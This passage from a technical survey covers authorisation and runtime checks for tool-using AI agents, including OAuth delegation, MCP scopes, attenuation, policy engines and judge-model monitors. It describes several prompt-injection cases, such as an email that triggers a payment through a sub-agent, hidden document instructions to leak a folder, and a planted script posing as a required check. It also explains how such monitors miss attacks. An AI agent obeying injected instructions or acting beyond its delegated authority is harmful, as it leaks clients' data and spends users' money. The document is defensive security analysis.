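| Answer requests as soon as feasible, within 30 days | The number of days | Whether an earlier answer was feasible |
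| Ignore protected characteristics when screening résumés | The fields the agent used | Whether a permitted field, such as a postcode, stands in for a protected one |
| Disclose no identifying information | Known names and account numbers in the text | Whether the remaining details identify someone |

The last rule is especially difficult to check. An email that omits a customer's name may still identify them by mentioning a rare illness and a small town. The firm could require the sender to tag each message that contains personal data, so that a program could check the tags. But as Garg and colleagues point out, a tag may not match the message it describes.

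A language model can read the text instead. Kainan and Hershman suggest keeping the model's verdict in a separate signed record, together with the policy, the logs it read and the version of the evaluator. ElBendary would let such a model raise a warning but not make the decision.

A model's verdict can help an auditor find violations, but it is weak support for a claim about every email. Suppose ten emails in a month disclose someone's identity, and the model catches 87% of such cases, roughly FaithDetector's rate for unfaithful claims. If its errors are independent, it has only about a 25% chance of catching all ten. An auditor can check the flagged emails by reading them, but would have to read all the others to find any violations the model missed.

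## Authorisation: granting permissions limited to a task

The mail gateway that delivered email 23 to a press address could identify the account that sent it, but did not check whether anyone had permitted the agent to send it. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether they may do what they are asking. An agent with a valid credential can still fail authorisation, because it can request actions that nobody delegated to it.

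*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the model's choice of a tool as a proposal, not an authorisation. Someone must decide beforehand how much of the user's authority the agent gets for the task.

### An agent with all its user's access

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes access in current agent systems as all-or-nothing. To let an agent add one event to a calendar, the user has to give it the whole calendar interface, so the agent can also read, move and delete existing events. If the user asks it to find room for a meeting, it might delete another event. An agent that works through a browser sees the entire page, including entries unrelated to the task.

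This happens because the agent often acts as the user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), if the OAuth standard is applied to agents without changes, the agent either replays the user's own access token or uses a static API key with broad powers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists browser use as another way agents impersonate users.

Broad access becomes dangerous when someone else can influence the agent. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for them. The program has authority from several sources and has no way to determine which authority should apply to the request.

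*Authorization Architectures* describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task was only to read. The sub-agent has a credential that permits payments, so the payment service accepts it and pays. Every credential in this chain is genuine. The attacker has no access to the payment service but causes the payment through the sub-agent, which does.

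Older programs could also be confused deputies, but an attacker had to send them a request. An agent can pick up the attacker's request from any document it reads, and it may comply in one run but not in the next.

### Delegating a task with OAuth

OAuth lets a user give one program limited access to data that another service holds. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. For the law firm's document agent, the procedure could work like this:

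1. The harness sends the employee to the firm's authorisation server with a request for a particular scope, such as reading folder 18.
2. The employee signs in there, reads the request and consents. The harness never receives the password.
3. The server issues a grant and gives the harness an access token that expires after 30 minutes.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request. The document store checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request.
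5. When the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the harness presents its token to the authorisation server and asks for a second one with a smaller scope and a shorter life. This step is token exchange.

If the finance sub-agent in the invoice case had received its token this way, it could have read invoices but not paid them.

OAuth fits agents imperfectly. *AI Identity* identifies two assumptions that agents break. The first is that a person is present to consent, and the second is that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. When an agent deletes old records at two in the morning, no user is present to consent. A related standard, CIBA, lets the user approve on a different device from the requesting one, so the data-retention manager could approve the deletion on a phone. The second problem is harder to solve. Token exchange can pass authority on, but *AI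 Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a chain of delegations that a service could verify cryptographically.

### A separate token for the delegation

South and colleagues propose three separate tokens, one for facts about the user, one for the agent and one for the permission. The user's token is the ID token that people already use when they log in to one website through another. It comes from an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities. The agent's token describes the agent and can include its documentation and known limitations.

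The third, the delegation token, is new. The user signs it, and it contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, the limits on the task, an expiry time and possibly an address for audit records. A service that trusts the provider can then check that this user authorised this agent to do this work. The agent could be registered with the provider automatically when the user creates it.

A token can record the limits of an agent's abilities as well as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient file, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and includes a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the token had recorded that the agent could read only text, the portal could have flagged the video for human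 review.

The proposal builds on standards that many websites already support, which is more practical than starting afresh. But each service still needs code to read the new token and enforce its limits. A portal that does not check the field about video will release the file as before.

### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect how narrow their permissions can be in practice. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, revised on 28 July, builds on OAuth.

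Suppose the document agent connects to a file server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its first request has no token, so the server rejects it. The server's reply gives the agent's client program the location of the authorisation server's details. It can also include the scope the request needs, which is `files:read` in an example from the MCP documentation. The client obtains an identifier at the authorisation server and sends the user there to approve the request. It then receives a short-lived token that works only at this file server, as WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) explains.

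An agent may use dozens of tool servers, and each can have its own authorisation server. The July revision tries to stop one authorisation server from accepting a reply or credential from another. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), a client must now check the issuer's identifier whenever a reply includes one, and must not reuse its credentials at a different authorisation server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the revision as a response to earlier confused-deputy failures and to confusion over which server a token was for.

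These changes make it clearer who issued a permission but do little to narrow it. A draft of the Model Context Protocol rules advises clients to request only the scopes they need. But if the server rejects a request without specifying a scope, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

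Permissions can also grow during a task. If the agent later needs to change a file, the client asks the user for an additional scope, a process known in MCP as step-up authorisation. Tabata notes that the client should keep the scopes it requested earlier. Starting with few scopes is safer than requesting them all at once, but after several hours the agent may have accumulated most of the scopes the server offers.

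These rules don't apply to some tools. Under another draft of the Model Context Protocol rules, authorisation is optional, and tool servers that use a local connection should take their credentials from their environment. A local server could therefore obtain a token as powerful as the one at PocketOS.

### Two rules for passing on authority

Three parties can limit what an agent does on a task. Users cannot delegate access they lack. The operator, here the law firm, can forbid things the user is free to do. The task itself requires only some of what remains. If each permission is a set of actions, the agent's effective authority is the overlap of all three:

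`S_0 = U ∩ O ∩ T`

U, O and T are the actions that the user, the operator and the task allow, and S_0 is what the main agent may do. When the main agent delegates to a sub-agent, and that sub-agent to another, each step may keep or shrink the set but never enlarge it:

`S_(k+1) ⊆ S_k`

When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it can pass on only permissions it holds itself. Security engineers call this attenuation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, makes attenuation mandatory and requires services to validate the entire chain of delegations. Together, the two rules guarantee that no sub-agent can do anything the user could not.

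Suppose an employee asks the document agent at 10:00 to summarise a folder and email the summary to an outside lawyer. The harness translates this into a request that is slightly too broad.

| | May read | May email | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (U) | Folders 17, 18 and 19 | Anyone | Any time |
| Operator (O) | All client folders | People on the firm's contact list | 30 minutes from approval |
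| Task as requested (T) | Folders 18 and 22 | The lawyer and her assistant | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Main agent (S_0) | Folder 18 | The lawyer | 10:00 to 10:30 |
| Sub-agent (S_1) | Folder 18 | Nobody | 10:05 to 10:15 |

The permission excludes folder 22 because the employee cannot open it, and excludes the assistant as a recipient because she is not on the contact list. The main agent can therefore read one folder and email one person for 30 minutes. It asks a sub-agent to write the summary, which requires reading the folder but not sending email. The main agent could not give the sub-agent access until 10:40, because its own permission ends at 10:30.

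At 10:08 the sub-agent opens a document containing hidden instructions to email the folder to a stranger, but it has no permission to send email. If it copies the instructions into its summary, the main agent may treat them as genuine, but it can't email the stranger either. The main agent could still send the lawyer a document from folder 18 that she should not see, because its grant restricts the folder and the recipient but not the attachment. The firm's policy P-7 prevents this by requiring the grant to include the attachment's fingerprint.

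The time limit can also leave the main agent with permission it no longer needs. If the email goes out at 10:12, the agent still has 18 minutes of authority after its work is done. *Authorization Architectures* describes this as authorisation decay, where a permission that was right at the start of a task becomes excessive later. Limiting the agent to a single email would help more than a shorter time limit, which might run out before the task is finished.

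The sub-agent can get its narrower token from the authorisation server through token exchange, or the main agent can make one from its own token. Macaroons are a type of token designed for the second method. Each holder can add conditions, such as a recipient or a time limit, but cannot remove earlier ones. The service that receives the token has to understand the conditions, so two companies that want to use macaroons together must first agree on what the conditions mean.

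Neither rule covers what an agent can learn by combining permitted actions. An assistant with separate permissions for a user's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that no single source reveals. *Authorization Architectures* compares this to an old problem with statistical databases, where a series of harmless queries can reveal a protected fact, and finds no settled solution for agents.

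### Roles, attributes and capabilities

The sets in the table still have to be expressed in a form that a program can check. Security engineers have several ways to do this, all older than language models.

| Model | Basis of the permission | Rule for the document agent | Weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The requester's role | Document assistants may read client folders | The same rule applies to every task |
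| Attribute-based | Facts about the requester, resource, action and circumstances | Read the folder if it belongs to the client in the task and the time is before 10:30 | Someone has to supply the facts reliably |
| Relationship-based | Links such as ownership or membership | Read folders of clients to whom the user is assigned | Cannot express whether a series of steps serves the task |
| Capability-based | Possession of a reference that nobody can forge | Here is a reference to folder 18 | A reference to "email" is still too broad |

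Roles are the easiest to manage. A firm can use them to keep the document agent out of the payroll system, but not to distinguish today's folder from yesterday's. Attributes can make that distinction, but the rule in the table requires knowing which client the task concerns. If the model supplies that information, the rule depends on the component it is meant to restrain.

Capabilities suit delegation well. The sub-agent receives a reference to folder 18 and cannot open folder 19 because it holds no reference to it. *Authorization Architectures* argues that confused deputies cannot arise in a system that follows this principle throughout, although none of the systems it reviewed does. This claim seems too strong for language models. The main agent in the example needs one reference for the folder and another for the lawyer's address, and a malicious document could still lead it to use them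 together to send the wrong file. Capabilities remain useful because they reduce the number of wrong actions the model can take.

The survey recommends combining the models, using roles for broad permissions, attributes for the circumstances of a call, and capabilities for permissions that an agent passes on.

AC4A, the design by Sharma and Grossman, applies permissions to data instead of to whole tools. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, and resources form a hierarchy like the folders on a computer. For a calendar, read access to one day looks like this:

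`Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15), read`

In AC4A, a permission for October covers every day in October, and a question mark in place of a value covers all values. Before a call runs, the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent holds from this set and allows the call only if nothing remains.

Suppose an agent requests to read the calendar from 15 to 17 October but has read permission only for the 15th and 16th. Subtracting the permitted days leaves the 17th, so AC4A refuses the call. Permission to write on the 17th would not help, because AC4A checks read and write permissions separately. The same scheme works for agents that use a browser, if the application specifies which parts of a page show which resources. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate it on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet.

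Each application's developers have to write the subtraction function, and a mistake there can undo the protection. The function must never return resources outside the original need, and it must never drop a resource that the agent has no permission for. The paper states that the first condition is enough to keep the check safe. But a function that always returned nothing would meet that condition, and AC4A would then allow an agent with read access to one day to read every day.

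AC4A also assumes that the permissions it receives are correct, and leaves the user or the company to choose them. Even a correct permission can reveal more than intended. For example, an agent allowed to read only this week's calendar events can learn about next week's from an entry marked "weekly".

### Turning a request into a scope

People usually describe tasks as goals, which do not list the operations and resources an authorisation server needs. An instruction to "summarise and send the report" does not specify which files the agent needs, who should receive the result or when the permission should end. OAuth scopes are often no more specific. For example, `files.read` does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents or the number of times the agent may read them. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can include such details, but somebody still has to work them out.

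South and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting an agent. Task scoping specifies what the agent may do, such as drafting a financial report, while resource scoping specifies which files, tools and services it may use. They prefer to build on resource scoping, because a company can list its folders but not every step that writing a report might involve. Resource limits also hold when an attacker has misled the model, since an ordinary program enforces them rather than the model.

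Under the proposal, a language model would translate users' plain-language requests into formal rules, so that users don't have to write the rules themselves. In the proposal's example, a user asks for access to the directories about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial folders. The model writes a policy that lists the project's directories and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user then corrects and approves the policy.

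The review is the weak point. A user can easily see that "financials2023" is on the list of exclusions, but may not notice that the list omits a folder of salary forecasts under another name, because nothing prompts them to think of it. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work. A rule that lists only permitted folders would be safer, because a forgotten folder would stay closed.

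*Authorization Architectures* reviews PAuth, a system that derives a precise scope from each part of a written task instead of granting one broad permission for the whole job. However, the parts can be ambiguous, and an attacker who can alter the prompt can ask for more than the user intended.

Scopes can also be too narrow. Suppose the report in folder 18 refers to a fee table in folder 19. The agent stops and asks for access, but the employee is in a meeting, so the lawyer gets her summary two hours late. After a few such delays, the employee may grant access to every folder for a month, which is worse than granting a slightly broader scope on the first day. South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, where users faced with frequent requests approve them without reading them. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends that designers report the share of attacks prevented along with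 wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, two measures on which a system that refuses everything would do very badly.

*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a platform whose agents start on a customer's computer with read-only access, no tools and no permission to act. Someone has to add whatever the work requires, which is inconvenient, but if the operator overlooks something, the usual result is a complaint that the agent cannot do its work rather than a deletion.

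### Finding permissions an agent does not need

Most existing agents did not start with an empty list of permissions, so their operators have to look for excess ones afterwards. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic methods can do this before an agent runs. It used 1,187 configurations from six sources, each listing an agent's capabilities, such as tools or permissions, and its task or role. The method has to flag the capabilities the task does not need.

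Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged capabilities that really were excess, and recall is the share of excess capabilities that the method flagged. The F1 score combines them:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)`

Flagging every capability as excess gives a surprisingly high baseline F1 of 0.601, because its recall is 1 by definition and its precision is 0.430, the share of capabilities that were excess. A combination of five simple rules reached an F1 of 0.654, with a precision of 0.511 and a recall of 0.910. The gain of 0.053 is small but probably real (95% interval 0.030 to 0.077). A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better, with an F1 of 0.695.

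On these figures, an agent with 100 capabilities and the average share of excess would need 57 of them and should lose the other 43. The rules would flag about 77, of which about 39 would be excess and 38 would be needed. An operator who removed all the flagged capabilities would eliminate most of the excess but would probably break the agent.

The pooled scores also hide large differences between the sources:

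| Source | Basis for calling a capability excess | Flag everything | Combined rules | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Two other models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | Two other models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | Two other models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent | It was one of the attacker's tools | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | The agent did not use it in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
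| Synthetic | The researchers had added it | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

The highest scores come from the least realistic data. In the InjecAgent configurations, the tool the user needs always comes first and the attacker's tools follow. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading their names, finds all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own data. The scores on the synthetic data also reflect how the researchers built the examples.

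On SWE-agent, neither the rules nor the model did better than flagging everything, but the answer key is doubtful because an agent may need a tool it did not use in one run. For MCP servers, the model's lead depends heavily on one server with 622 capabilities, which the model did not assess.

The remaining two sources are CrewAI, a framework for building agents, and n8n, a tool for automating workflows. Zhao and colleagues consider them the best evidence about the methods themselves, and the scores on them are low. The two models that produced the answer keys also agreed least on these sources, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key. The researchers propose having a person check a sample by hand, which could settle the question.

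For now, an operator can use such a scan to decide which permissions to question first. Records of which permissions the agent uses over many runs would be better evidence than one configuration file, although a permission needed only for the annual accounts would look unnecessary for most of the year.

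## Authorisation: checking each action before it runs

The document agent's grant lets it email one outside lawyer until 10:30. At 10:12 it sends her the summary the employee asked for. At 10:14 it sends her an internal memo from the same folder, which gives the lowest settlement the client would accept. Both requests carry the same valid token and go to the same permitted recipient, so a mail server that checks only the token accepts both.

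*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds the same gap in commercial products. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role. The check can block a function that the role lacks, but it can't distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one because the agent's credential doesn't identify the employee or the task. Giving the agent fewer tools wouldn't help, since both emails use the same tool, and a log would record the memo only after it was sent.

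### One decision at the enforcement point

The enforcement point pauses the tool call and passes facts about it to a policy engine, a program that compares them with the rules. *Authorization Architectures* lists seven kinds of fact. The table gives them for the 10:14 email, with invented values and shortened fingerprints.

| Input | Value for the 10:14 email | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Employee, law firm, document agent | The token and the harness's record of the delegation |
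| Operation | Send an email | The tool call |
| Target | The lawyer's mailbox | The tool call |
| Arguments | Message text; attachment with fingerprint d8 | The tool call, with the fingerprint calculated by the enforcement point |
| Scope | Email the lawyer the attachment with fingerprint 4a | The grant |
| Time and history | 10:14, one email already sent, grant ends at 10:30 | The clock and the log |
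| Origin of the instruction | A document in folder 18 | Labels that the harness attaches to text |

Policy P-7 limits the grant to the approved attachment, and the memo's fingerprint differs from that attachment's, so the engine blocks the email. In other cases it may allow the call or refer it to a person. The enforcement point then records the inputs, the decision and the rule behind it, whatever the outcome. Oswal and Cadeddu also link each record to the version of the action's definition that applied at the time, because a later change to the definition could alter what the record appears to mean.

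When an agent attempts an action that no rule covers, Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses it and adds it to a list for an operator to decide whether to define it. A person who gets a refusal usually reads the error and stops, but an agent may retry thousands of times, so the list has one row per type of action instead of one per attempt. It records parameter names but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

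### A rule in a policy language

Companies can write these rules in a policy language, which keeps them separate from the agent's code. The example below uses Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. The names in it are invented.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"document-agent",
  action == Action::"send-email",
  resource == Mailbox::"outside-lawyer"
)
when {
  context.attachment == context.approvedAttachment &&
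  context.time < context.grantExpiry
};
```

The first part specifies who may do what, and to which resource. The second requires that the attachment match the approved one and that the grant not have expired. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so if this is the only rule, the agent can send the summary but not the memo. It could still send the summary fifty times before 10:30, because the rule doesn't limit the number of emails.

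A formal language also makes it possible to check the rules themselves. He and Yu (2026) note in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* that software can translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and test whether they have a given property. The firm could check, for example, whether any combination of its rules would let the agent email an address outside the contact list. Such a proof covers only the rules, so the engine will still apply a correct rule to false information if the harness supplies the wrong fingerprint.

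Someone still has to write a rule for each task. Progent, a system that checks tool names and arguments against a policy, can have a language model draft the policy from the user's request. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Progent requires approval before the policy can expand. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a method that plans the permitted steps from the user's task and a fixed list of tools before the agent reads any outside content, so a malicious document can't influence the plan.

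### Prompt injection and the origin of data

The agent may have sent the memo because a document in folder 18 contained an instruction to send it. The model receives the employee's request and the document as text in the same prompt, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the document as an instruction. This is prompt injection, and it makes the agent a confused deputy, because the agent follows the document's instruction using the employee's authority to send email. *Authorization Architectures* argues that the possible harm depends on what the agent is permitted to do at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is.

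Developers can filter suspicious text or train models to ignore it. Both make successful attacks rarer, but an attacker can keep trying. If a defence fails against 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

Authorisation can also depend on where data came from. The harness labels each piece of text by its source, such as the employee, a document or a tool's output, and passes the label on to anything derived from it. The enforcement point can then require the recipient's address to come from the employee or the contact list. If the address came from a document, the enforcement point blocks the email without having to recognise the document as malicious.

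A system called CaMeL builds this separation into how the agent runs. It works out the steps of the task from the user's request, and a special interpreter carries them out. A document can supply values for those steps but can't add new steps, even if its text misleads the model. This makes the agent less flexible. CaMeL suits a request to summarise a folder better than a request to do whatever the client's latest email asks, because the steps of the second task depend on the email.

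Labels can also block legitimate work. The summary of folder 18 is drawn entirely from documents, so a rule against emailing anything derived from a document would stop the task. Checking each argument separately avoids this, because the firm can allow document text in the body of the email but not in the address field. An injected sentence could still end up in the summary and mislead the lawyer.

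*Authorization Architectures* suggests another rule, which requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get fresh authorisation before it writes or sends anything. This rule is easier to enforce, but the document agent reads untrusted content in almost every task, so it would need approval nearly every time.

Labels must also stay attached to data when an agent summarises or stores it, which is an open problem. If an agent saves an injected instruction to its long-term memory without a label, it may treat the instruction as trusted in a later session.

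### Checking in the harness, at a gateway or at the service

*Authorization Architectures* traces an attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to read the salary information from the HR system and then email it. How a check can respond depends on where it runs.

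| Location | Available information | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the earlier steps, the full call and the origin labels | Calls from a script or sub-agent that bypass the harness |
| Gateway | The token, recipient and content of each message | The task and the origin of the request, unless the harness passes them on; messages sent by another route |
| Service | The token, the exact operation and the current state of the data | The user and task behind the token; what the agent did elsewhere |

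The harness can refuse both steps because neither is part of the task and both come from the invitation. A mail gateway receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it must either accept the email or block all email to outside addresses, including wanted messages. The HR system may be able to check only the agent's credential. However, if a sub-agent contacts the HR system directly, the check in the harness never runs, and only the HR system can refuse the request.

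The harness therefore has the most information, but an agent can bypass a check there more easily than one at the service. *Authorization Architectures* recommends checks in several places. Oswal and Cadeddu add that a check inside the agent's own process can fail along with the agent, and that the same team can change both in one release.

Oswal and Cadeddu also object that gateways control which services an agent can reach but not the details of a request, such as the amount of a payment. That is true of many general gateways, but a mail gateway can inspect recipients and attachments, as the one in the March audit did.

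Checks at the three locations can all miss what a script does once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check to system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. In one test, an injected instruction presented a planted script as a mandatory preliminary check. A tool-call check would have examined only the command to run the script. AgentBouncer stopped the script when it tried to overwrite a file of cloud credentials. System calls reveal little about an email's purpose, so this check can't replace the others.

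### The Aegis experiment

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested a system that intercepts each tool call before the harness runs it and sends the call to a separate server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, however deeply nested, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract. It then compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies the company's own policies. The system allows calls of low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy and holds high-risk calls for a person to review.

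The researchers ran 48 attacks, and Aegis stopped all of them. Eleven were SQL injections, which hide commands in a database query, and eleven were prompt injections. The rest included attempts to run system commands and read sensitive files.

Aegis's perfect score on a curated set of 48 attacks is weak evidence of how it would handle others. The researchers drew the attacks from documented techniques, and Aegis has patterns for the same kinds of attack. The test shows that Aegis recognises attacks its developers knew about, but not how often it would miss a new one, or how well it would do against someone who had read its open-source code and written an attack to avoid the patterns. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants and that it offers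 no protection when a call bypasses it.

They also ran 500 harmless calls, and Aegis wrongly stopped six (1.2%). At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have:

`10,000 × 0.012 = 120 wrong blocks a day`

The estimate rests on only six errors, so the true number could plausibly be from about 55 to 260. At two minutes each, reviewing 120 would take a person four hours.

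All six errors involved database queries with an "or" condition, which is also common in SQL injections. An agent searching for accounts that are closed *or* inactive could match the same pattern, so a company whose agents mostly query databases should expect more errors. The company can exempt a particular tool, but this may also let through a real injection that uses that tool.

Speed is less of a concern. Nian and colleagues report that intercepting and recording an action adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, based on 1,000 calls through Aegis. For 99% of those calls, the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the delay over a task with 200 tool calls adds up to less than two seconds, which is often less than the model takes to produce a single reply. The researchers ran the server locally, so a distant one would add network delay. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also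 worked on Aegis, cite these results as evidence that such checks are practical, but state explicitly that the results do not prove the checks make agents safe.

### Fixed rules and judge models

Pattern matching can flag a suspicious command, but it can't show whether an ordinary-looking call serves the user's task. To check that, some systems use a judge model, a language model that reads the task and the proposed call and answers "allow" or "block".

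Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested five judge models on 1,081 synthetic tool calls, in Chinese and in English translation. The table shows the results for three of the models and for a pair of models run in sequence. Each range covers both languages.

| Judge | Attacks stopped | Harmless calls stopped | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8–98.0% | 37.5–37.7% | 0.6–0.7 s |
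| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2–98.5% | 9.7–20.1% | 0.9–1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0–95.4% | 3.2–12.3% | 1.0–1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9–92.6% | 1.9–6.7% | 2.8–3.0 s |

In the last row, GPT-4o-mini reviews only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B blocked, and a call stays blocked only if GPT-4o-mini also blocks it. This reduces false alarms, but an attack gets through if either model misses it.

About half of the calls behind these figures were attacks, far more than most companies would encounter. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 daily calls are attacks. GPT-4o-mini, at its error rates on the Chinese data, would block 93 attacks and 317 harmless calls, so only 22.7% of the calls it blocked would be attacks. Ge attributes this percentage to the best local model (one that runs on the company's own hardware), but the paper's error rates for that model, Qwen2.5-14B, give about 9% at best.

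The judges had more trouble with malicious plugins, which do the requested work but also something harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught 94.2% of these in English but only 75.0% in Chinese. The test is a poor guide to current systems because GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, generated the test calls as well as judging them, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the judge.

More recent systems combine several methods. *Parallax* (2026) tests one such system at two levels of strictness. At the default level, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 harmless calls, although 50 calls are too few to show that its false alarm rate is really zero. The three attacks it missed were actions that looked plausible out of context, such as deleting a temporary file. At the strictest level, it blocked all 280 attacks, but also 36% of the harmless calls.

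*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with patterns from past runs, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends ambiguous cases to a language model. It reportedly stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. The 95.1% figure counts whole runs, so it isn't directly comparable with Ge's figures for single calls.

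A wrong refusal doesn't always make the task fail. AgentBouncer, which uses a judge model to check system calls, wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. Only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result, because command-line tools can often carry on after a refusal. A company comparing such systems should count failed tasks as well as wrong refusals.

In *AgentBouncer*'s comparison, AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, both missed attacks and blocked harmless work. AgentBouncer's developers ran that comparison, and the results of a rule-based system depend heavily on who writes its rules.

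Designers disagree about how to combine fixed rules with review by a model. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) evaluates a hybrid in which a model generates a comment on every call but fixed rules make the decision. The model's false alarms then can't block work, but every call has to wait for the model's comment. The method in *Least-Privilege Auditing* uses ordinary code to check every call against the plan and uses a model to review only the calls that depart from it.

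The second arrangement seems better for routine work, since most calls avoid the delay. *Authorization Architectures* argues that a fixed rule should enforce prohibitions with no exceptions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without approval, whatever risk score a model gives the call.

### Permission that changes before the action takes effect

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the enforcement point calculates the fingerprint of the approved summary, and a background program replaces the file before the mail software reads it. The agent sends the wrong document even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem.

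Referring a call to a person makes the gap longer. Aegis can hold a call for up to five minutes while it waits for an answer, and the deletion agent might not act until hours after the database's owner has approved a list of accounts. A customer might reopen one of those accounts in the meantime.

He and Yu propose giving an agent permission for one action on one resource within a limited time. The permission can also require another check just before the action runs. In their example, an agent wants to shut down a cloud server that appears unused, and its permission can require a last check for traffic to the server.

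Even a last check leaves a brief gap in which the facts can change, unless the same system performs the check and the action together. A database can test an account's status as part of the deletion, and a mail gateway can calculate the fingerprint from the copy it is about to deliver. This is much harder when the facts are in another system. If the document agent confirms in the client database that the lawyer still represents the client, the firm could dismiss the lawyer a moment before the email goes out, and the mail gateway could not detect the change.

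Withdrawing permission causes a similar difficulty. *Authorization Architectures* proposes a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels the task after 45 minutes. The database should refuse a query at minute 50, even if the agent still has its credentials. The test also covers a query that is already running when the user cancels.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch at every authorisation, so withdrawing an agent's permission takes effect at its next action instead of when its credential expires. The check does not stop an action already in progress. It also makes every action depend on the authorisation service. If that service fails, the system refuses all requests, which is safer than allowing them but stops the agents.

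Reusing earlier decisions would save time, but a stored decision can wrongly cover a new call. In 2 of the 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer, its cached policies allowed too much. According to *Authorization Architectures*, extending the withdrawal of a permission to sub-agents, stored data and pending calls remains unsolved.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a firm allows an agent to send at most 100 client records in one email. The agent could send the firm's whole list of 1,200 clients in twelve emails, each within the limit. Checking each email separately would reveal no violation.

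A running total would stop this if all the firm's agents shared it. If three agents each had their own counter, together they could send three times the daily limit. The same applies to spending limits.

Other combinations depend on the order of events. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send external emails, but not to send an external email after reading the file. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a policy language with rules about combinations of tools, and other systems check each call against a history of earlier ones. But as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, a system can enforce such a rule only if it observes all the calls involved. If a script reads the file and the harness doesn't record it, the rule won't block the later email.

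The hardest case is inference, where an agent combines permitted sources and works out something that none of them contains. Counting records wouldn't help, and a rule can't list every conclusion someone might draw. Tracking where data came from can show which sources contributed to an answer, but not how much the answer reveals.

*Authorization Architectures* rates ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorising agents. At least one family substantially meets each requirement except one, which is to limit what an agent can learn or disclose by combining permitted steps. Information-flow control and provenance tokens partly meet that requirement, and the other eight families don't address it. These are the authors' own ratings of the literature they reviewed, so they may have missed a suitable method. Limits on simple totals are already feasible, but the finding looks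 sound for limits on what an agent can infer from combined steps.

A firm can reduce the risk by giving the agent access to fewer sources for each task. That also makes the agent less useful, since people often want an agent because it can combine information from many sources.

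## Human approval of agent actions

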